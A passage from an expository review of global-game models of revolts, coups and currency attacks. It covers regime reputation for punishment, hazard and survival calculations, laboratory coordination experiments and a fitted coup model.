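
| Standard deviation of strength | Best punishment c* | Collapse threshold | Chance of surviving a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 98.6% |
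| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 99.96% |

A regime with predictable strength needs only a small margin of safety, so it punishes less and lets the threshold rise towards its mean strength. In the limit, c* falls to 0.43 and the threshold reaches 0.7. We can then infer little more from μ exceeding 1/(1 + c*) than that the regime has chosen to deter revolt. It is more useful to ask which regimes are able to do so.

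Luo doesn't answer this with a number, but the incentive condition provides one. Suppose that strength hardly varies and that a punishment of c is just enough to deter revolt. The regime then survives almost every period, so V(c) is close to (1 − κ(c))/(1 − λ). If it lost its reputation everyone would revolt, and since its strength is below 1, V(0) is close to zero. Putting these values into the condition gives

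κ(c) ≤ λ(1 − κ(c))/(1 − λ)

which simplifies to

κ(c) ≤ λ

A regime can therefore maintain a reputation only for punishments that cost no more than λ. With κ(c) = c²/4, the harshest of these is 2√λ, so the lowest threshold the regime can achieve is 1/(1 + 2√λ).

| Weight on the future λ | Harshest credible punishment | Lowest possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
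| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.35 |
| Close to 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

A regime with these costs can't deter revolt if its mean strength is below one third, however patient it is, because punishing harshly enough would cost more than it earns by staying in power. If punishment cost a quarter as much, a very patient regime could be safe with any mean strength above 0.2, but it would need a mean strength above 0.5 if punishment cost four times as much.

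Some regimes could deter revolt and still come out ahead, but they can't make the threat of punishment believable. For example, a regime with a mean strength of 0.4 and a λ of 0.5 needs a punishment of about 1.5, which reduces its payoff by 0.56. If a law forced it to punish, it would survive and earn the remaining 0.44 in every period, worth about 0.88 in total. Without a binding promise, it will fall almost immediately. Once it has survived a revolt, punishing the rebels would reduce its payoff by 0.56 now to protect a future worth only 0.44 today. Citizens know it would let the rebels go, so a reputation for punishment can't save it.

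### If strength lasts from one period to the next

The regime in Luo's model draws a new strength every period, so citizens learn nothing from its survival about how strong it will be next period. They do learn about its type from how it punishes, but even a regime with a perfect reputation can draw a low strength. In the running example, one in ten regimes falls in each period, however long it has ruled.

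In practice, a regime's strength usually persists, so a government with a loyal army this year will probably have one next year. If strength never changed, surviving one revolt would help protect the regime from the next, as in the 2007 model of Angeletos and colleagues. Multiple equilibria could then return, and Luo's model would no longer give a single prediction. The regime's reputation would still affect how many people joined any new revolt.

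In the 2024 version, Luo names correlated strength as a promising extension and suggests that the best punishment might then vary over time. If the regime lost something by changing the punishment, it might do so only when conditions had changed a lot, much as governments sometimes replace a strict central banker with a lenient one.

Huang's *Defending against Speculative Attacks* (2017) combines reputation with strength that does persist. According to Luo, it is the only other study of a dynamic global game with a policymaker concerned about reputation. Speculators receive many signals about a lasting state of the economy, and the policymaker can pay to defend against an attack. An unravelling argument leads to a single equilibrium, in which the policymaker's reputation completely outweighs the speculators' incentive to attack together. Nobody attacks, so the policymaker never pays for a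 defence.

Luo's regime, by contrast, still faces occasional revolts and gives up some of its payoff to punish in every period it survives. This could be because, unlike in Huang's model, strength is temporary and the regime acts after a revolt has failed rather than while it is under way. Luo considers this model better suited to autocrats, since people can see them carrying out repression at a loss to themselves. Huang's equilibrium would suit a central bank whose resolve nobody doubts enough to test.

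### Who is there to punish?

The visible cruelty in Luo's model partly reflects the assumption that the regime incurs the cost κ(c) whenever it survives, whether it has defeated half the population or nobody. Yet when private signals are precise, regimes above the threshold face hardly any rebels. In the running example, if the errors in private signals have a standard deviation of 0.01 and citizens expect a punishment of 1.25, the regime would survive a revolt by more than 1 per cent of the population in only about 2 per cent of periods. In most other periods, it would incur a cost of 0.39 to punish almost no one.

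This makes sense if κ(c) is the cost of a permanent apparatus of prisons, informers and police, which the regime must fund even in quiet years and which citizens can see. The model fits less well if the cost comes from the punishments themselves, through sanctions or lost workers, because that cost depends on how many people the regime punishes.

If the regime bore a cost for each rebel it punished, it could threaten severe punishments at almost no cost in a normal period, because hardly anyone would rebel. The threshold's lower limit of one third would no longer apply, and regimes much weaker than that might survive. A regime would have a strong incentive to show mercy only after a large revolt had narrowly failed, when it would have many people to punish. Luo writes that the model can allow costs to vary with the size of the revolt under certain technical conditions, but the published calculations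 use a fixed cost.

A cost per rebel would also make it harder for citizens to learn what kind of regime they face. If nobody rebels, a ruthless regime and a merciful one behave the same way, so citizens can't tell them apart. A strategic regime could therefore neither lose nor build a reputation in a period without rebels. Luo avoids this problem by letting everyone see the chosen punishment even when nobody rebels.

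The model also requires citizens to think the regime might be a commitment type that always punishes as harshly as the regime would most like to be known for, because a regime can imitate only types that people think possible. That preferred punishment depends on the regime's patience and on how much its strength varies. In the 2024 version, the regime solves this by announcing at the start how harshly it will punish, and citizens allow for the possibility that it will always keep its word. Without such an announcement, if citizens could imagine only a mild commitment type, with a c of 0.5, the regime in the running example would have a 57 per cent chance of surviving each period.

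Citizens often learn about punishment from rumours and incomplete reports, and reputation can be fragile when signals are noisy. In *The Fragility of Reputation Effects*, Vong studies short-lived players who are slightly wrong about the signals that a commitment type would produce. Arbitrarily small mistakes of this kind can eliminate reputation effects, even though the long-lived player never has to leave the game. For example, if people believe that a truly ruthless government would leave traces that no actual government leaves, then even a government that punishes every rebel may fail to convince them that it is ruthless.

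## How long does each model say a regime will last?

We can predict how long a regime will last from its collapse threshold only if we also know how strong regimes tend to be and how their strength changes. We can then calculate the hazard, the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a period falls during it. Combining the hazards of successive periods gives a survival curve, the share of regimes still standing after any number of periods. We calculated the hazards and lifetimes below ourselves from the models' equations, except where a source is named.

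### If strength never changes

In the fixed-strength game of Angeletos and colleagues, a regime falls in a given period if its strength is above the old threshold but not above the new one. Let P(y) = Φ(√α(y − z)) be the prior probability of a strength of y or less. The hazard in period t is then

hₜ = [P(θ\*ₜ) − P(θ\*ₜ₋₁)] / [1 − P(θ\*ₜ₋₁)]

The top line is the probability of the range between the two thresholds, and the bottom line is the probability that the regime has survived so far.

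In the running example, the prior's mean and precision are both 1. The first threshold is 0.217, and no attack is possible in period 2. In period 3, a cautious attack raises the threshold to 0.30 and a bolder one raises it to 0.48.

| | Hazard | Share of all regimes still standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 22% | 78% |
| Period 2 | 0% | 78% |
| Period 3, no attack | 0% | 78% |
| Period 3, cautious attack | 3% | 76% |
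| Period 3, bolder attack | 11% | 70% |

Any of the three outcomes is possible in period 3, so the model gives a range of survival curves. But no threshold can exceed 0.5 in this example, so at most about 31 per cent of regimes ever fall. The rest last forever, which makes the average lifetime infinite.

An outsider who knows only the prior should expect these percentages. The hazard drops after an attack because the attack has removed the weakest regimes, while the survivors are as strong as they were before.

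In this model, a regime doesn't become safer just by lasting longer, and its risk of collapse can rise after a long quiet spell. Suppose that every signal has a precision of 1 and nobody attacks after the first period. The hazard is then zero from period 2 until period 49, when an attack becomes possible again and the hazard can reach about 8 per cent. By period 100 the maximum hazard is 11 per cent, because people have learned more and could bring down a wider range of regimes.

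A large failed attack has the opposite effect. A regime that survives the bolder attack in period 3 has about a 1 per cent chance of ever falling, compared with about 12 per cent for a regime that has faced no attack since the first period.

### If strength is new every period

In Luo's model, strength varies independently from period to period around a mean of μ, and the threshold stays the same as long as citizens expect the same punishment. If s is the standard deviation of strength, the hazard is always

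h = Φ((θ\* − μ)/s)

The chance of surviving t periods is (1 − h)ᵗ, and the average lifetime is 1/h, counting the period in which the regime falls. In the table, private signals are almost exact and the punishment is fixed at 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

| Mean strength μ | Standard deviation s | Hazard | Average lifetime in periods | Still standing after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
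| 0.6 | 0.1 | 16% | 6.3 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.3% | 44 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 84% | 1.2 | Almost none |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 98% | 1.02 | Almost none |

The lifetime depends only on how many standard deviations separate the regime's mean strength from the threshold. A mean one standard deviation above the threshold gives 6 periods, two give 44, and three give about 740. If the mean is above the threshold, halving the variation in strength can therefore raise the lifetime from 6 periods to 44. A regime with a mean below the threshold does slightly better if its strength varies more, since only an unusually good period can save it.

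In practice the regime would adjust its punishment. In the earlier example with a mean strength of 0.7, reducing the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average lifetime from about 10 periods to about 70, compared with about 190 if the regime kept punishing as harshly as before. Luo's October 2025 version gives every period equal weight, so the value of holding power is the regime's payoff per period multiplied by the number of periods it expects to survive.

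The hazard here doesn't depend on the regime's age or on past revolts, provided the regime keeps punishing. A regime in the first row will last another 6.3 periods on average, whether it is new or forty periods old. But in the Markov equilibrium, a single failure to punish raises the hazard from 16 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Luo suggests that the threshold helps explain why regimes that look alike can survive for very different lengths of time. The size of this effect depends on how much strength varies. Take two regimes with mean strengths of 0.49 and 0.51. If the standard deviation of strength is 0.005, the first lasts about one period on average and the second about 44. If it is 0.1, they last 1.9 and 2.2 periods on average, which is too close to tell them apart from their records.

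Identical regimes can last for different lengths of time by chance. Of those in the first row of the table, about one in six falls in the first period, while one in ten lasts more than thirteen periods. We therefore can't infer much about a regime's underlying strength from how long it survived.

### If strength drifts

In the random-walk model of Morris and Shin, the market needs a minimum level of confidence to support a currency, and an attack begins when the fundamentals fall below it. Everyone learns the peg's strength at the end of each period, so the hazard in the next period depends on that strength. With p = 0.5, private signals of precision 1 and steps with a standard deviation of 1, the figures are:

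| Strength last period | Hazard this period |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

A peg whose strength goes from 2 to 1 to 0.5 becomes more likely to fall as it gets older, and one whose strength rises becomes safer. Two pegs with the same strength last period face the same risk, even if one is a year old and the other is thirty.

An outsider who can't see a regime's strength may still notice that its risk of collapse varies with its age. In *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, Aalen and Gjessing (2001) study how such patterns arise when a quantity moves randomly until it hits a barrier. They have medical survival in mind, but we can treat the distance to the barrier as the amount by which a regime's strength exceeds a fixed collapse threshold. This simplifies Morris and Shin's model, in which the threshold moves with last period's strength.

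Suppose that strength declines by an average of 1 per unit of time, and that its random movements have a variance of 1 per unit of time. Aalen and Gjessing's formula then gives the hazards below. These are rates, so they can exceed 1. A rate of 2 means that about 2 per cent of the surviving regimes fall in the next hundredth of a unit of time.

| Starting distance from the threshold | Time 0.1 | Time 0.5 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 5 |
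|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Regimes that start near the threshold face the greatest danger at the beginning, and those that survive have mostly drifted away from it. Regimes that start far away are safe until they have had time to decline. For regimes that start in between, the hazard rises and then falls. All three hazards eventually approach 0.5, because the distribution of strength among surviving regimes stabilizes, with a constant share close to the threshold.

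The average lifetime is the starting distance divided by the average rate of decline, or 0.2, 1 and 3 in these cases. If strength has no tendency to decline, every regime still falls eventually, but the average lifetime is infinite. Half of the regimes that start at a distance of 1 fall by time 2.2, but 8 per cent are still standing at time 100, and in a few, strength rises so far above the threshold that they last almost indefinitely. The average is also infinite in the fixed-strength game, but there it is because most regimes never fall.

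### Why old regimes may look safer

The overall hazard can fall even if nobody learns anything and no regime becomes stronger. Suppose that half of all regimes have a mean strength of 0.7 and half have a mean of 0.6. Strength varies independently each period with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is always 0.5. The hazard is then constant for each regime, at 2.3 per cent for the stronger ones and 16 per cent for the weaker ones. The weaker regimes tend to fall sooner, so the stronger ones make up a growing share of the survivors and the overall hazard declines.

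| Period | Strong regimes' share of those still standing | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 65% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 79% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 3.0% |

The average hazard among surviving regimes falls by two-thirds in twenty periods, though no regime's own hazard changes. The regimes last 25 periods on average, because half of them have a hazard well below the first-period average of 9.1 per cent. If every regime had a hazard of 9.1 per cent, the average lifetime would be 11 periods.

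*An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik, 2003) builds this kind of selection into a model of coups. A dictator depends on a small group of "kingmakers" and makes investments that raise their export profits. When export prices are low, preventing a coup takes more investment, and below some trigger price the dictator doesn't find it worthwhile. More able dictators can invest more cheaply, so they survive lower prices. Prices are independent from year to year, so a dictator of a given ability faces the same risk of being overthrown each year. The kingmakers may learn how able their dictator is, but this doesn't affect whether they stage a coup, because any dictator who wants to stay offers them just enough to prevent one.

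For example, suppose that able dictators fall in the worst 5 per cent of years and less able ones in the worst 20 per cent, and that half of new dictators are of each type. Someone who knows only how long a dictator has ruled should put the risk of falling at 12.5 per cent in the first year and about 7 per cent in the eleventh. Someone who also knows past export prices can tell whether any year was bad enough to topple a less able dictator. If there was no such year, the dictator's survival is no evidence of ability, and the risk is still 12.5 per cent after ten years. If there was one, the dictator must be able, and the risk is 5 per cent regardless of when the bad year came.

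Gallego and Pitchik prove in general that once we know the worst price a dictator has survived, the length of the reign adds no information. They suggest that including such extreme shocks in a statistical study should weaken the apparent effect of time in office. Differences between countries in the number of kingmakers, or in how risky a coup is for them, could also produce a falling average hazard.

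The worst price plays much the same role here as the highest past threshold in the fixed-strength game, but survival changes what the attackers do only in that game. Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017) applies a similar idea to military officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime survives the first period, the officers all know it is relatively strong. They may then refrain however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to refrain. An individual regime can therefore become safer by surviving, whereas in Gallego and Pitchik's model only the average changes.

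Different explanations can be hard to distinguish using the hazard alone. Aalen and Gjessing give the example of heart attacks, after which the death rate is very high at first and then drops sharply. One model fits the data well by assuming that some patients are much frailer than others. But the rate would also drop if all the patients started close to death and the survivors soon moved away from it. A decline in the risk of coups could likewise come from lasting differences between regimes, chance changes in their strength, or what potential plotters learned.

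### Observations that would tell the models apart

Information about past attacks and current strength would be more useful than the regime's age. The table assumes that people in the fixed-strength game receive no news except private news about the regime's strength, and that Luo's regime is in the Markov equilibrium.

| What to observe | Fixed strength | New strength every period | Drifting strength, revealed each period |
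|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks soon after a large failed one | None for a while | As likely as before | Depends on the strength revealed |
| What predicts collapse, besides current strength | Past attacks, what people have learned, and which equilibrium they play | The punishment people expect | Strength last period |
| Conditions just before collapse | May be unchanged | An unusually weak period | A fall in strength |
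| Share of regimes that never fall | Can be large | None | None |
| A failure to punish defeated attackers | Not part of the model | Near-certain collapse next period | Not part of the model |

A narrow escape would be especially useful for telling the two models apart. Suppose a regime with a strength of 0.3 survives an attack with a threshold of 0.217. In the fixed-strength example, it can't fall in the next period, but in the drifting-strength example, everyone learns how weak it was, and it has a 63 per cent chance of falling. The difference is less clear if people in the fixed-strength game can see how large the failed attack was, since they may then attack again immediately.

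Finding regimes of equal strength but different histories would also help. Suppose two regimes have a strength of 0.35 in the fixed-strength game and people's estimates have a precision of 100. If one has just survived the cautious attack and the other has faced no attack since the first period, only the second is in immediate danger. In Luo's model, both would fall if citizens expected a punishment of 1, because 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.5.

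Selection complicates comparisons between regimes, because those that have survived a large attack are probably stronger than average. They may therefore face fewer attacks later even if nobody has learned from the failure. A better test would follow the same regime before and after the attack. It would have to compare how often people attack the regime rather than how often it falls, since a regime can collapse only once. Fewer attacks after the failure would support the fixed-strength game only if the regime's strength and the expected punishment had stayed about the same.

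The share of regimes that never fall is a weaker test, because no one can observe regimes forever. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, about 90 per cent of regimes would survive a century, and their survival curve would look almost flat.

A statistical model's assumptions can also rule out some of these differences before the model is fitted to data. Baker and colleagues, for instance, treat each country in each year as a separate game, so potential plotters in their model learn nothing from a regime's survival the year before.

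## Do people in laboratory experiments attack as the theory says?

People in laboratory experiments do use thresholds, but they often attack more readily than the theory predicts, and better information can shift their thresholds in the opposite direction to the predicted one. An experimenter can fix a regime's strength, let people attack it, and see what the same people do next, which is rarely possible with real regimes. Experiments can also separate three claims that the models combine: that people attack only on one side of a threshold, that the threshold lies where the theory predicts, and that it moves as predicted when people's information changes.

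### Do people use thresholds?

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared attacks under public and private information. The design details and figures here come from the working version, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*. In groups of 15, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona chose between options A and B, and the instructions never mentioned currencies or attacks. A paid a fixed amount, T, of 20 or 50 points. B, the attack, paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, so the critical probability p was T/Y.

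The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y meant both a larger prize and a weaker regime, so people should attack when Y looks high. Under the harder of two rules, an attack needed 10 of the 15 people to succeed when Y was 40 and 5 when Y was 60. Under the easier rule, it needed 6 people when Y was 40 and 3 when Y was 60. A lower threshold, the value of Y above which people attack, means more attacks here, whereas in the basic game a lower threshold means fewer.

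In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in 12 each person saw only a private signal within 10 points of it. Each session had 16 rounds, and in each round everyone made ten decisions, shown in no particular order so as not to suggest a threshold. Even so, in 92 per cent of cases, a newcomer's ten choices in a round fitted a sensible threshold. About 11 of the 15 people chose this way in the first round, and at least 13 did in each of the last four.

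Later experiments found much the same, with rates of about 90 per cent. But this is weak evidence about how people reason. Heinemann and colleagues point out that a threshold is the best reply whether others use thresholds or choose at random. Someone could easily arrive at one without ever thinking about other people's beliefs.

### Are the thresholds where the theory puts them?

The table gives the average individual thresholds of first-time participants over the last four rounds of each treatment. The best threshold for the group is T, because a successful attack pays more than the safe option whenever Y is above T. With public information the theory allows many equilibria, so the prediction shown is the global game's limit as private errors vanish.

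| Safe payoff T | Rule for success | Best for the group | Predicted, public | Observed, public | Predicted, private | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 20 | 33 | 26 | 32 | 30 |
| 20 | Stiffer | 20 | 44 | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| 50 | Easier | 50 | 60 | 53 | 61 | 55 |
| 50 | Stiffer | 50 | 64 | 53 | 66 | 57 |

People attacked more readily than predicted in seven of the eight cases. With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the differences were too small to reject the theory. With a safe payoff of 50, the theory's predictions were off by 6 to 9 points.

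With public information, a cruder rule predicted the level at which attacks began to succeed better than the global game did. The rule assumes that each person expects every other person to attack with probability two-thirds, independently of the rest. Its prediction was within 2 points of the actual level in 64 per cent of treatments, compared with 18 per cent for the global game. But Heinemann and colleagues chose two-thirds after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

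The theory's defenders can point out that it predicts the direction of change correctly. A higher safe payoff raised the threshold in every comparison, so people did attack less when attacking meant giving up more. The stiffer rule also raised thresholds by about 12 points when the safe payoff was 20, close to the predicted rise of about 10. When the safe payoff was 50, the rule had almost no effect, although the theory predicted a rise of 4 or 5. A government could therefore use the model to judge whether a measure will discourage attacks, but not to calculate how many pegs it will save.

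Rigos (2022) suggests another defence of the theory, based on a two-player investment game. A small change in the visual display led some people's chance of investing to vary smoothly with the state of the economy, and led others to switch abruptly. The smooth strategies fitted the risk-dominant equilibrium on average, while the abrupt ones came closer to the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. The theory predicts a single outcome only for smooth strategies, so it does not cover bold play by people who switch abruptly. This defence would narrow the theory's scope, because many people in attack experiments switch abruptly.

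### Does public information make attacks erratic?

With a safe payoff of 20 and the stiffer rule, both attacking and staying out are equilibria for any publicly known Y between 20 and 76. Yet thresholds varied little between groups: the standard deviation was 4.5 points with public information and 4.0 with private signals. If groups had picked an equilibrium arbitrarily, their thresholds should have differed widely.

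Within sessions, public information made attacks slightly easier to predict. The range of Y in which some attacks succeeded and others failed averaged 2.6 points with public information and 3.7 with private signals. In the published article, Heinemann and colleagues conclude that predictability was about the same in both cases. With public information, successful attacks began at a Y about 2.5 points lower, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points.

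These results count against the warning that public information brings back self-fulfilling crises. One reply is that telling everybody Y doesn't make it common knowledge, since people in experiments rarely reason through more than about three layers of beliefs about beliefs. The "public" game may therefore still contain the kind of doubt that theorists deliberately build into global games. This helps explain why a single threshold emerged, but it also suggests that transparency is less dangerous outside the laboratory than the theory implies, because people there probably don't reason much further either.

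In a different set of coordination games, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) found that the group's overall behaviour was fairly predictable but did not match any Nash equilibrium.

### What do people do after a failed attack?

In *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*, Shurchkov tested a two-stage version of the 2007 model of Angeletos and colleagues. Each member of a group of 15 received a private signal of a regime's strength and decided whether to attack, at a cost of 20, 50 or 60 points. Attackers made a net gain only if the regime fell. If it survived, the group could attack it again in a second stage.

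People attacked less readily after a failed attack, and new, more precise signals then made them more willing to attack. The model predicts both effects. The regime's strength was fixed within each round, so the drop can't be explained by the regime getting stronger, as it might be in a real crisis.

In the first stage, people attacked more readily than the theory predicts. When asked how many of the other 14 they expected to attack, they also gave higher numbers than the theory predicts. Shurchkov therefore attributes the excess to beliefs about other people. A defender of the theory can point out that someone who expects others to be too bold has good reason to be bolder too, so a modest initial mistake can sustain itself. People also had limited practice at the second stage, because many regimes fell in the first.

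The cost of attacking had less effect than Heinemann and colleagues found. Attacks were clearly smaller at a cost of 60 than at a cost of 20, but attacks at a cost of 50 did not differ significantly from either. A moderate rise in interest rates might therefore deter attacks less than a central bank expects.

The drop in attacking after a failure fits the model, in which people learn that the regime is stronger than some minimum. But people might also avoid attacking simply because it has just cost them money. The reported beliefs favour an explanation involving other people's behaviour, though they don't show that anyone worked out the minimum.

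*Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov, 2016) tests whether the repeated game has several equilibria by having an outsider who knows nothing about the regime make an announcement. People have no reason to react if only one equilibrium is possible, but the announcement may help them settle on one if there are several. The announcement significantly changed the chance of a successful attack only when the theory allowed several equilibria. The groups in the 2004 experiment had no such cue, which may be one reason their thresholds were so similar.

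In the two-stage game, a collapse ended the round, but everybody then moved on to another regime, so people had little future play to lose, unlike the players in Chassang's and Steiner's models. The other experiments described here don't test permanent exit either, and they don't test the kind of reputation for punishment that a regime has in Luo's model.

### Do more precise signals have the predicted effect?

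Szkup and Trevino varied the precision of private signals in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* and found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In their experiment, 202 New York University students played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. Attacking cost 18 tokens. An attack earned the prize if both partners attacked and the prize was above zero, or if one attacked alone and the prize was at least 100. The prize was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50.

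As in the 2004 experiment, the theory predicts that people will attack when the prize looks high enough. If they see the prize exactly, the best threshold for the pair is 18 and the risk-dominant one is 36, where p is one half. When signals are noisy, people should rely on the shared knowledge that the average prize is well above the cost, and attack readily. As signals improve, they should rely on it less and the threshold should rise towards 36.

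| Standard deviation of signal errors | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when people also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 29 |
| 20 | 19 | 36 | 41 |

With very precise signals, people moved towards the threshold that was best for the pair rather than the risk-dominant one. When they saw the prize exactly, more than three quarters chose the threshold that was best for the pair. With signal errors of 1, their greater willingness to attack earned them an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with 23.6 in the predicted equilibrium.

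Szkup and Trevino asked some participants to estimate the prize and the chance that their partner would attack. Estimates of the prize were accurate except when signals were very noisy, so most of the discrepancy with the theory came from beliefs about the partner. People with precise signals were more optimistic that their partner would attack than the theory implies, and people with noisy signals were more pessimistic. These beliefs were close to how partners behaved, so people responded sensibly to one another without reaching the predicted equilibrium.

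Attitudes to risk can't easily explain the pattern, because people would have to dislike risk when signals were noisy and be extremely fond of it when they knew the prize exactly.

A more promising objection is that two people who play together 50 times can build trust that a crowd of speculators can't. Szkup and Trevino partly answer it with a check in which people changed partners every round. With precise signals, players' thresholds were still close to the best one. But the check still used pairs, which are much easier to coordinate than a crowd.

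*Information quality and regime change*, by Helland, Iachan and colleagues, reports a similar reversal in larger groups. They divided 160 students in Norway into 16 groups of ten and used the 2004 experiment's payoffs, with a safe payoff of 20 and the stiffer rule scaled down to ten people. Signals were within 10 points of Y in half of the groups and within 20 in the other half.

| Largest signal error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold in the first round |
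|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.4 | 37.1 |
| 20 | 37.8 | 42.8 |

According to the theory, noisier signals should have made people attack more readily, because a successful attack might then bring a very large prize. In the experiment, noisier signals instead made people more cautious. The evidence for this reversal is modest (p = 0.08 when each group counts as one observation), but the evidence that the effect differed from the prediction is stronger (p = 0.03). Thresholds in the two treatments also grew closer over the eight rounds, so experience may reduce the discrepancy. Still, Helland and colleagues report similar results when they use every round.

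In both experiments the prize grew with the state, whereas in the basic game it is fixed. The reversals therefore don't directly contradict the basic game's result that, when people have no initial view of the regime, the threshold is 1 − p whatever the precision of their signals. But if in the basic game, too, noisy signals make people doubt that others will attack, its threshold will also depend on precision, and regimes whose strength is hard to judge will be safer than the theory implies.

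The reversals also make the evidence on repeated attacks harder to interpret. In the 2007 model, precise new signals revive attacks because people rely less on the regime's past survival. But the second-stage signals in Shurchkov's experiment may have encouraged people to attack because precise signals make them optimistic that others will attack too. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving equally precise signals to people who hadn't seen an attack fail and comparing the increase in attacks.

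In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let participants pay for more precise information. Those who chose more precision set lower thresholds than predicted, while those who chose less set higher ones. Their 2025 paper, *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, reports an experiment that did not involve attacks. People relied too heavily on private information when their payoff depended on others, but not when they decided alone. This again suggests that the main difficulty is predicting other people.

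### Can limited reasoning explain the results?

The elimination argument may need dozens of steps, and few people are likely to complete them. Level-k models assume that each person takes only a small number. A level-1 person responds to a simple guess about how others behave, called level 0, which need not describe any actual person. A level-2 person responds to level-1 people, and so on.

Helland and colleagues use this idea to explain why noise made people cautious. They suppose that level-1 people expect everyone else to attack, so they attack at almost any Y that beats the safe payoff. Level-2 people need a signal high enough to suggest that most level-1 people will attack.

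| | Signals within 10 points | Signals within 20 points | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 threshold | 21 | 22 | 22% |
| Level-2 threshold | 34 | 43 | 56% |
| Equilibrium threshold | 52 | 52 | 22% |

If errors are at most 10, a level-2 person with a signal of 34 thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that Y is high enough for every level-1 person to attack. If errors can be as large as 20, she puts that chance below 30 per cent, because more people might have misleadingly low signals. She therefore needs a higher signal before she attacks. The average threshold across the three groups is about 35 with small errors and 40 with large ones, which matches the direction of the observed change.

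To get this fit, Helland and colleagues have to assume that people dislike risk. Without that assumption, the model's thresholds for levels 1 and 2 are too low, and the estimates classify 71 per cent of people as equilibrium players. The model also allows so much error that it is hard to refute. Helland and colleagues estimate that people depart from their type's exact rule 94 per cent of the time and instead choose by a noisier rule that still favours options with higher expected payoffs.

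Level-k reasoning also doesn't easily explain the experiment on pairs. Szkup and Trevino found that it could match the subjects' thresholds only if the level-0 guess changed with the precision of the signals. But level-0 players aren't supposed to think strategically, so their guess shouldn't depend on precision. Level-k reasoning has done better with the 2004 data, which Terri Kneeland found a level-k model fitted better than full rationality did.

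The two approaches overlap if level-1 people treat every attack size as equally likely, the shortcut that Morris and Shin described. In that case, when signals are very precise and everyone has the same payoffs, we can't tell from people's choices whether they reason through the whole chain or stop after one step.

Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, separates these possibilities by giving players different payoffs, so that the global game and the rule that treats every attack size as equally likely predict different choices. The simple rule predicted people's actions better. In an earlier version with the same title, Heinemann (2023) reports that the global game failed to predict the direction of changes and that simple level-k models also outperformed it.

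All attackers in the basic game have the same payoffs, so defenders of the theory can keep its threshold of 1 − p as an approximation without claiming that people reach it by long chains of reasoning. This defense is weaker when attackers differ a great deal, as when a few large funds speculate alongside many small traders, because the global game's prediction then depends on that reasoning, which people don't seem to follow.

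## Do recorded coups, currency crises and protests fit the models?

Outside the laboratory, records usually show only whether people attacked and whether the regime fell. Researchers therefore have to infer how strong the regime was and what people knew from these outcomes, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions they make.

### Fitting the game to coups

Baker and colleagues fit a one-shot global game to 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021. Coup attempts took place in 839 of them, failing in 463 and succeeding in 376.

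A country may have few coups because its regime is hard to overthrow or because nobody has much to gain from overthrowing it. To separate these explanations, Baker and colleagues divide each year into two stages. In the first, people learn the benefit b of a successful coup, measured relative to the cost of a failed one. If b is zero or less, there is no coup. If b is positive, there is always an attempt, and in the second stage people play the basic game with p = 1/(1 + b) to decide whether to join. Baker and colleagues can therefore identify the benefit from how often coups are attempted, and the regime's strength from the share that succeed, after allowing for the effect of the benefit on the threshold.

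Benefit and strength each have an average that can depend on the country's characteristics, plus a random part with a standard deviation of 1. When the model leaves out these characteristics, the estimated average of the benefit b is −1.40. This makes b positive in 8 per cent of country-years, about as often as coups occurred. When b is positive, it averages about 0.45, which gives a p of 0.69.

The size of coups indicates how noisy private signals are. If signals were almost exact, everyone would join the coups that were going to succeed and nobody would join the others, so the 463 failed coups would have had no participants. With noisier signals, participation changes more gradually with the regime's strength. Suppose the collapse threshold is 0.3. If signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, between 10 and 90 per cent of people join only when strength is between 0.12 and 0.38. If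 the standard deviation is 1, the range is −1.5 to 1.1. A large number of coups of intermediate size is therefore a sign of noisy signals.

No dataset records how many people took part in each of hundreds of coups, so Baker and colleagues infer participation from the type of coup. They assume that at most 10 per cent of potential participants joined a coup recorded as a conspiracy, and that at least 90 per cent joined one recorded as popular. They treat all other coups as intermediate. This measure is rough, because a conspiracy can include most of the key officers, and most of the army can stay out of a popular coup.

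### Is there a single threshold?

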